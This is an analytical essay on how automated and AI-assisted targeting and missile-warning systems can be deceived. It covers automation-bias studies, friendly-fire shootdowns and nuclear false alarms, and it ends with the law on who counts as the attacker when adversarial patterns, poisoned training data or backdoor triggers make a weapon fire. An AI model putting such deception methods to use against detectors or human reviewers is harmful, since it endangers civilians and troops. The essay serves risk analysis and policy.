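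A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this over-reliance. Student volunteers monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Volunteers with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, the volunteers using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

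An experiment published in 2024 by Colin Holbrook and colleagues came closer to targeting. Volunteers judged from briefly shown pictures whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, then decided whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot gave them a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, most volunteers changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The task was designed to leave people unsure of their answers, so it made some sense to defer to the robot. A real operator may be just as unsure when looking at a blurred shape under a tree.

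Neither experiment used trained crews. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task and found that reliance on AI varied with what people knew about it. Those who knew least were somewhat averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This gives some reason to think that training could help.

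People can also trust software too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecast, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. A crew that has wasted several missiles on dummies may well hesitate when a real launcher appears, which also helps the deceiver.

Rare errors are also easy to miss simply because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers in 2005 to search pictures of cluttered bags for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A detector that is nearly always right may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its occasional mistakes.

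Time pressure makes a false detection harder to catch because it limits the analyst's ability to gather new evidence. An analyst with an hour can send another drone or wait to see whether the launcher moves, but if there is only a minute, they can do little more than look again at the picture that fooled the detector.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two shootdowns by Patriot missile systems during the invasion of Iraq are the best-documented examples of people acting on a computer's mistake. Patriot's computer classified objects by criteria that engineers had programmed, so the cases are direct evidence about automation but only indirect evidence about detectors trained on data.

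In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a fault at almost every check. Engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. One criterion was a missing transponder reply, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that the cockpit gave no warning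 of. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of what other units could see.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the aircraft the computer had mislabelled. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The American investigation blamed the misidentification on the transponder failure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a transponder reply would have prevented the shot, but listed the transponder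 as one of several contributory factors.

Automation had a larger role in the next shootdown. After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the false missile's expected position, it switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

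Nobody in that chain had identified the F/A-18 as a target. The safeguard that commanders had added led to the shot, because an order intended to prepare the system caused it to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The interference was accidental, but an enemy could use an electronic decoy to create a false track on purpose, and the rest of the sequence would look the same.

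The base rates were as bad as in the launcher example. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in at least two million observations is an error rate of no more than one in a million. But American units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

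A series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that this information was never included in operator training. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed that people should make the final decision, but argued that having a person at the console is not enough. He wrote in 2017 that a system run by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He added that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script.

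Requiring more approval before firing also makes it harder to stop real attacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule effectively stopped Patriot from defending against them. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

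Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had been launching. One jet went down after its two crew members ejected. The missile fired at the other jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

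Combining data from independent sources gives little protection when those sources fail together. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, several sources that could have corrected the mistake were working poorly at the same time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an intermittently failing identification system, a degraded data link and a surveillance aircraft with radar trouble. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land.

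The operators had just come on shift and didn't know that the identification system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that investigators blamed a false belief that the identification system and data link were working. An aircraft without a friendly label looks suspicious to a crew that trusts its equipment.

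Gettysburg's captain, not the ship's combat system, decided to fire. That system, Aegis, is highly automated, and its software contributed to the mistake by failing to handle identification data properly. The Navy later found the same identification problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Neither TWZ nor Marine Corps Times reports whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as cruise missiles.

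Time pressure only partly excuses the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigation concluded watchstanders across the carrier's strike group had both the information and the time to prevent it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor cohesion, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. Most of the people involved in the decision shared the same false picture, so they provided few independent checks.

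### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Much less is known about the friendly-fire losses of 2026. On the night of 1–2 March, during the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

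That wording suggested missile batteries on the ground. Rogoway (2026), writing for the defence news site TWZ, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. The US military had not publicly confirmed this when AVweb published *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. If the report is right, a pilot probably made the decision to fire three times. The pilot may still have been acting on a label from a radar or a ground controller, but there is no public evidence either way.

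New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether the Kuwaiti crew, its software or both failed to recognise the jets' identification signals. The question is fair but does not establish that AI had any part in the shootdown.

In June 2026, three men presented as Iranian pilots told state television that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American camp (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if the story is true, an attack by real aircraft is not a false signal, though it would have made it more reasonable for a Kuwaiti pilot to expect enemy jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* notes that the threat was real, since a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian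 bombers that same week.

The cause of the most recent loss is even less clear. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", a phrase the Pentagon now uses instead of "friendly fire". Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and American forces in the area. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, writes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, reports that officials have not explained how the other aircraft came to target the F-16, what type of aircraft it was or whether it fired a weapon. The role of automation is unknown until the investigation reports, so the loss cannot yet be counted as an AI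 accident or ruled out as one.

### Whether review and fusion catch most deception

In defense of the present arrangements, none of these shootdowns is known to involve enemy deception, and equipment faults explain much of what went wrong. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and a working identification system should have identified the Super Hornets. People also catch some deceptions, as Ukraine's 42nd Brigade did with the dummy Kozerog launcher.

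This reply is convincing for slow targeting, where analysts have several kinds of sensor and time to use them. It also holds for adversarial patterns, as Danks argued, provided that the reviewer sees the original image. It is much weaker for air defence during a raid. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews failed to catch accidental errors, so there is little reason to expect them to do better against deliberate deception. Repairing identification equipment would help friendly aircraft but not a civilian bus, which has no military transponder.

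Checks that reject most decoys can still leave more decoys than real targets. In the launcher example, the detector and the human reviewer together reject 24 of the 40 decoys, but the final list still contains 16 decoys and only 9 real launchers. With the thermal camera added before the human check, about eight launchers and one decoy would remain, so the combined checks would have rejected nearly 98% of the decoys.

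Those figures are invented, and there seems to be no public record of how many decoys a fused, human-reviewed system rejects in war. But they show that the result depends on whether the decoys fool both sensors. If the deceiver puts a heater in each decoy, so that the thermal camera also reports 80% of them, about 13 decoys will reach the final list alongside the eight launchers, and the reviewer will have a reason to approve each one because two sensors agree on it.

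## Deceiving early-warning systems

A false detection in a missile-warning system could, in the worst case, lead a government to fire nuclear weapons at a country that had not attacked it. These systems have produced false alarms several times, but no enemy is known to have caused one. The false alarms are therefore good evidence of how operators catch errors, but weaker evidence of how they would handle deliberate deception. The American system is by far the best documented.

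### From a launch to a decision

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts most of the way to its target. The hot exhaust gives off infrared radiation that satellites can detect. The United States uses six Space-Based Infrared System satellites and a network of smaller ones for this, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024).

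After infrared satellites detect heat, ground radars look for the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this two-step check a fundamental feature of the design. Radars detect solid objects rather than heat, so the two kinds of sensor seldom make the same mistake. The military calls this check dual phenomenology, and it also appears in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises the instruction and warns that a newer one may have replaced it.

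People assess the two kinds of evidence together. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, judges whether North America is under attack. In 1980 the duty officers at four command posts made this assessment through three levels of conference call. They held a missile display conference to check an ambiguous signal, a threat assessment conference to bring in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference to bring in the president.

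Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. Missile warning therefore consists mostly of dismissing things that are not attacks.

Only the president can order a nuclear launch. A missile from another continent arrives in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. To respond before the first explosion, the country has to detect the missile, assess the threat and get the president's decision in that time.

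### What a deceiver would have to imitate

Fooling the satellites would require an infrared source of the right brightness that climbs and accelerates for several minutes. A large fire on the ground does neither. Air also absorbs much of the infrared that the sensors use, so a fire looks dim from orbit, whereas a missile looks brighter as it rises above the thickest air. Two satellites viewing the same area from different angles can also locate the source in three dimensions.

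A real rocket is the most convincing imitation of a missile launch. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket, the Black Brant XII, set off an alert in Russia because Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar crews. *Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) shows the rocket's path alongside an attack that Russian officers would have had reason to fear, a nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind their radars. Real objects also caused two of the four American threat assessment conferences. One followed the detection of a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and the other followed the launch of four Soviet missiles for training. In all these cases the sensors had detected something real, and people had to judge whether it was an attack.

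False radar echoes would have to match what the satellites had reported. Once its engines stop, a missile above the atmosphere follows a path set by gravity, so its position and velocity at one moment show roughly where it came from and where it will land. An electronic decoy can fake distance and speed, but the radar also measures direction, so the decoy would normally have to be in line with the false missile. A second radar in another country would detect the decoy in a direction that didn't match the false missile's position. Faking a 200-missile attack would require 200 tracks that stayed consistent on every radar that should detect them.

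The fake attack would also have to make sense to the people assessing it, in its size, targets and timing. The United States has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so a false attack is exposed when the missiles should have landed and nothing has exploded. A government willing to wait until then can't be tricked into a nuclear war by false warning alone.

Independent sensors protect very well against accidents. Suppose satellites report 78 possible threats a year, the number that led to conferences in 1979, and the radars falsely show an attack once a year at a random time. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so a false radar report would come within half an hour after a satellite report about once in 225 years. That figure doesn't apply to a deceiver, who would choose the timing. But a deceiver would still have to fool both kinds of sensor, which is so difficult that probably only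 a major military power could fully imitate an attack.

Inserting false data into the computers that combine and relay the sensors' reports would be easier. Two of the best-known false alarms began in that part of the system.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the outcome to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some satellite and radar data directly. Within a minute, officers there noticed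 that those sensors showed no attack, and they judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020, and the duty officer there ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

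Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the error because the sensors showed nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the supposed attack followed no logical pattern. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts, a fault it later corrected.

The senators concluded that the human part of the system had worked, but Pavel Podvig, a researcher who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), thinks that people followed checklists too readily instead of using their judgement. In his reconstruction, about three minutes after the alarm began, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, yet the episode lasted 33 minutes and escalated to a threat assessment conference. Three days later the error returned while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and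 Strategic Air Command sent its crews to the bombers again.

On 26 September 1983, a false signal from a satellite sensor led the Soviet early-warning system to report five American missile launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sensor picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds over a missile base in Montana. Soviet satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the long path through the air would absorb stray sunlight. But the high clouds lay above most of that air, and near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor.

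Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and he knew that engineers had rushed the satellites into service. Chatham House adds that he became suspicious because the computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, and that he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Radar showed no missiles, but it could detect them only in about the last 15 minutes of flight, so the lack of a detection early on proved little. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

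Operators with direct access to the sensors quickly caught the two American errors. In 1983 the correct decision depended much more on Petrov's own belief that a real attack would begin with many missiles. A deceiver who knew this would simulate hundreds of launches. The same belief could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with only a few missiles.

### Local air defence works to different rules

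The satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also warn troops of short-range missiles, but the rules for using the data differ. For local warning, commanders have adopted what the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning, which means they accept more false reports in order to get reports as fast as possible. The instruction requires strategic warning to be unambiguous.

| | Local missile warning | Nuclear attack warning |
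|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often a few minutes or less | Up to about 30 minutes |
| Doubtful reports | Send quickly and correct later | Confirm with a second kind of sensor |
| Who can order fire | A battery crew or local commander, depending on the rules | The president, in the United States |
| Early response | Take shelter or fire an interceptor | Steps that can be reversed, such as starting bomber engines |

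These rules make local warning the easier system to deceive, because a single false track may be enough to trigger a shot. They also limit the damage, since a wrongly fired interceptor can kill an aircrew but does not by itself start a nuclear war.

Hayes points out, however, that the two systems share satellites and ground stations, so bad data could affect both. The instruction also lists a mistake called event mistyping, which includes reporting a local missile as a strategic one. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a local missile report, but in a crisis the site commander can reduce this to one. This saves seconds, but a crisis is also when someone is most likely to attempt deception.

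### What AI could change

No nuclear-armed state appears to have published a detailed account of how it uses AI in missile warning. Hayes assumed in July 2026 that AI applications supplement the American warning system, but named none. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to support and speed up human decisions. Claims about how AI affects nuclear warning therefore rest mostly on argument rather than observation.

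AI should improve early warning in some ways. Software could compare every satellite and radar report with the combined display within seconds. During the 1980 false alarm, such a comparison would have shown that no satellite or radar had detected the missiles reported in NORAD's messages. Faster assessment would give a president more time to think, unless military planners used the time saved to demand a faster response.

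The lack of real examples is harder to overcome. No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a model on tests, space launches and simulations. The 1979 training tape was a simulated attack, so a model trained on simulated attacks might well have classified it as real.

Testing on past events has limits too. Suppose a model had judged all 3,703 routine events in 1979 and early 1980 correctly. If the events were independent, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,230, with 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise about three false alarms in the next 18 months with the same workload. The test also wouldn't measure how well the model handles deliberate deception, since none of the events is known to have involved any.

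AI could also combine many weak signs of an attack, such as troop movements, radio traffic and news reports. Starting in 1981, the Soviet Union tried this without AI in Operation RYaN, a large intelligence effort to spot preparations for an American first strike. Chatham House writes that the reports were often inflated and inaccurate, and that they increased demand for further reporting.

One false report could distort such a model's estimate. Suppose the odds of an attack on a given day are 1 to 100,000, and the model checks for 20 signs, each twice as likely to appear before an attack as on an ordinary day. If all 20 appear independently, the odds double 20 times, and the probability of an attack rises to 91%. If all 20 come from one forged report repeated through different channels, the odds should double only once, reaching 1 to 50,000, but software that does not track where reports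 came from will still calculate 91%.

An officer would find it hard to challenge that number. In 1980 an officer could phone NORAD and confirm that no sensor had detected a missile. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. Even a sceptical officer would have little to check, and over-reliance on automation would make the problem worse.

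Forged images, voices and messages could reach leaders without passing through the warning system. In 2017, somebody sent false alerts by phone and social media ordering American military personnel to leave South Korea. In a survey reported in King's College London's *New study analyses impact of emerging technology on nuclear safety*, experts feared that deepfakes and false satellite signals could leave leaders with less time and understanding in a crisis. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises a similar warning by Erin Dumbacher, who worries about forgeries combined with automated warning. A leader who has just watched a forged video of enemy generals planning an attack may be more willing to believe that an ambiguous radar track is a missile.

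### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

Strategists in the late 1950s feared that a small nuclear power might trick the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction without being changed itself. Donald Kobe defined it in 1962 as a nuclear war between two powers brought about by a third party's actions. James Johnson revived the idea in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) and extended it to terrorists and other groups that fake an attack.

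Johnson's argument starts with two nuclear powers in a crisis, each afraid that the other will strike first. A third party then plants false evidence that one of them is about to attack. The threatened government cannot quickly tell who made the evidence or whether it is true, and it fears losing its weapons if it waits, so it strikes first. The other government, which had not planned an attack, retaliates against what looks like unprovoked aggression. The third party could also deceive both governments at once, so that each blamed the other.

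Johnson illustrates this with four fictional scenarios. In one, a third party floods social media with false satellite images that show a country moving its mobile nuclear launchers. In another, hackers feed the rival's AI-assisted intelligence system a deepfake of generals planning a first strike. The other two involve a false-flag cyber operation and a swarm of small surveillance drones. In these scenarios, AI makes forgery easier, and forgers can also deceive software, which may process the false material before any person sees it.

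Critics of the original idea objected that if either superpower discovered the plot, it would destroy the small country responsible. Johnson accepts this for states but answers that a terrorist group with apocalyptic aims might not care. However, the groups least afraid of retaliation are also the least able to trick satellites and radars into detecting a missile attack. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version of the argument published by the Modern War Institute, Johnson concedes that less sophisticated groups probably could not attack early-warning systems today, but expects AI to make such attacks easier.

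The scenarios also move very quickly from a forgery to a launch. A government that saw false pictures of mobile launchers could look for them with its own satellites or call the other side. The shorter article acknowledges that software might expose the forgery, or that private diplomacy might settle the matter. *Politically unthinkable*, a study of nuclear-use scenarios, objects more broadly that such scenarios generally ignore how governments have behaved in crises and wars involving nuclear powers.

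Johnson's real examples are much milder than the scenarios. In one, a false news story in 2016 claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. The story fooled Pakistan's defence minister, which is alarming, but he only replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious.

NORAD's operators assess warnings of an attack, but they cannot authorise a nuclear launch. Another part of the argument depends on the mistaken idea that they can. Johnson writes that they have less than three minutes to assess a first warning and decide whether to authorise a nuclear response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that leaders have strong reasons to keep launch decisions for themselves. In China, for instance, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear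 weapons.

That objection is a convincing reply to the fear that AI will launch missiles by itself, but it does not answer Johnson's main point, because a leader who keeps full authority can still act on false information. The most believable danger is a forgery that makes a real crisis worse, rather than one that starts a war from nothing. This danger is probably greatest between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where missiles arrive sooner and there are fewer sensors to check a claim against. Johnson's recommendations include better authentication of orders and more training. Hayes suggests that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures, so that each knows how the others check an alarm.

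### Pledges of human control

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise is broader, because "informing" a decision should include missile warning. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge.

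The UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it.

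China, India and Pakistan abstained, so the resolution won no support from any country that has nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, were not surprised. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a vote against this one did not cancel the earlier promises. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's wider resistance to international rules on AI. During the same session, American diplomats warned that another resolution, on military AI in general, could lead to centralised global control of the technology.

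None of these texts explains what a person must be able to see for their control to be meaningful. An officer could approve every warning and a president could make every decision, as promised, while both relied on the same false assessment. In 1979 and 1980 the officers could do more than approve a warning, because they could look at the sensor data and see that there were no missiles.

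## Who counts as the attacker when a deceived weapon fires

Suppose a deployer guards an occupied town with automatic sentry guns. A deceiver hands out shopping bags printed with a pattern that the guns' software labels as a rifle, and the guns shoot the people carrying them. The deceiver may have wanted these people shot but fired no weapon, and the deployer, who owned the guns and switched them on, did not want to shoot them.

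Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, uses a case like this in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) to ask which side carried out the attack. He worries that if the answer is unclear, each side will call the other the attacker and neither will take the precautions required of an attacker. No public test has shown such a bag working against a weapon, but the case shows how the competing legal answers differ.

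### What makes an act an attack

No treaty rule expressly covers weapons that use AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026), so lawyers start from general rules. The most important are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, although both accept some of its rules as customary law.

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence "against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive, so a side that is only defending itself can be an attacker. The act doesn't have to look violent. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. By the same reasoning, handing out a printed bag could be an attack.

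The label matters because an attacker has more duties than the other side.

| Duty | Attacker | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Protect civilians under its own control, as far as feasible | Yes | Yes |
| Do everything feasible to check that the target is military | Yes | No |
| Choose the means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Yes | No |
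| Call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Yes | No |

The deceiver has to weigh the likely deaths against the military advantage only if handing out the bags is an attack. In that case, the deceiver has to go through the whole list before giving away the first bag.

### Deception as an ordinary ruse

The traditional answer is that the weapon's deployer remains the attacker. Additional Protocol I permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make it act recklessly, as long as they break no other rule and don't abuse legal protection. Price (2020) quotes the treaty's examples, which are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. An expert manual on air and missile warfare adds false electronic, optical or acoustic means, and Kwik thinks this describes adversarial patterns very well.

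If enemy misdirection makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped it is still the attacker. The same is true of a deployer whose guns are deceived, because it chose to field guns that a shopping bag could fool. Holding the deployer responsible gives it a strong reason to test its weapons.

This answer works best when a careful deployer could have detected the deception. Kwik imagines a tank crew that obeys a radio order to attack friendly forces and kills a soldier and several people at a market. Most people would blame the crew for foolishly obeying. The bags are different because a person would see only a bag, so even a careful deployer may notice nothing wrong until the guns fire.

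Even if the bags count as a ruse, they can still be unlawful. Every ruse must comply with the rest of the law of armed conflict, as Maxime Nijs of Ghent University points out in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026), published on Articles of War, a website of the US Military Academy at West Point. Kwik agrees that even a deceiver who is not the attacker may not use a pattern when it will obviously cause a massacre in a crowded street.

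### The Oslo Manual

The Oslo Manual, a non-binding text published by a group of legal experts in 2020, contains the most developed rules on interference with another side's weapons. Under the manual, someone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. For example, a hacker who takes over a drone and fires its missile is the attacker.

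Most deceptions give the deceiver only some influence over the weapon. As Kwik reads the manual's commentary, the result then depends on what the deceiver knows and wants:

- If the deceiver knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a category of target, of the deceiver's choice, responsibility passes to the deceiver.
- If the deceiver intends the weapon to hit civilians or to fire indiscriminately, responsibility also passes to the deceiver.
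- If the deceiver can only foresee that the weapon will fire indiscriminately, the deceiver may have broken the duty of care, but the deployer remains the attacker.

Someone who hands the bags to shoppers, knowing what the guns will do, has chosen a category of target and is clearly responsible. However, the commentary is about cyber hackers, and Kwik applies it to a printed bag by analogy. He also finds it odd that two deceivers who cause the same indiscriminate fire should have different duties because one intended it and the other only expected it.

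The manual also considers two sides struggling for control of a weapon that then crashes and harms civilians, and concludes that it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either. CCDCOE describes a similar hypothetical case in which State B hacks a missile that State A has fired, both states struggle for control, and the missile lands in a neighbourhood in State B. Investigators can't tell who was steering at the end. CCDCOE argues that State B would still bear some responsibility if it could predict that its hacking would put its own people at greater risk. State A might also be at fault if it had left the missile easy to hack.

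That answer seems better because each side made a decision before the struggle began, and investigators can examine those decisions separately. The problem hardly arises with the bags, since nobody is struggling over the controls when the guns fire.

### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

Kwik argues that the deceiver should count as an attacker whenever the harm was reasonably foreseeable to the deceiver. He divides deceptions into five strategies:

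- **Military false positive:** the deceiver wants the weapon to fire on the deployer's own forces.
- **Civilian false positive:** the deceiver wants the weapon to hit civilians, for instance to turn local people against the deployer.
- **Agnostic false positive:** the deceiver wants the weapon to waste its shots and doesn't care whether it hits a bus or a tree.
- **False negative:** the deceiver wants the weapon to overlook its troops or treat them as harmless.
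- **Random drop:** the deceiver wants the weapon to make more errors of any kind, perhaps so that the deployer stops trusting it and withdraws it.

His table uses terms from criminal law for the deceiver's state of mind. "Knowingly" means being virtually certain of the harm, and "recklessly" means suspecting that it is highly probable.

| Strategy | Harm to the deployer's forces | Harm to civilians | Is it an attack by the deceiver? |
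|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Purposely | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Purposely | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | None | None | No, though a broader reading is possible |
| Random drop | Recklessly or none | Recklessly or none | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

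Kwik disagrees with the Oslo Manual about deceivers who foresee indiscriminate fire but don't intend it. He argues that if even a reasonable deployer cannot detect the pattern before the weapon fires, only the deceiver can take precautions for nearby civilians.

An attack is not necessarily a crime. A deceiver who makes a drone fire on the deployer's tanks is attacking a lawful target, but must first consider whether civilians are close by. The deceiver in the market case has no lawful target. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik describes the same case with turtle figurines instead of bags, and concludes that handing them out broke the ban on attacking civilians and might be a war crime.

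What a deceiver can foresee depends heavily on timing. Suppose someone poisons a model's training data so that the model fires more readily, but the deployer won't use it until next month, at a place the deployer chooses. Kwik thinks the harm is then too uncertain for the poisoning to be an attack, although it may still break the duty of constant care. A backdoor is much more likely to count as an attack because the deceiver decides when and where to show the trigger.

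Published government views on cyber operations give his test some support. CCDCOE lists Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States among the states that count foreseeable indirect harm when deciding whether an operation is an attack. One example of such harm is the deaths of intensive-care patients after someone cuts a hospital's electricity. A shooting caused by a printed bag is a more direct result than those deaths.

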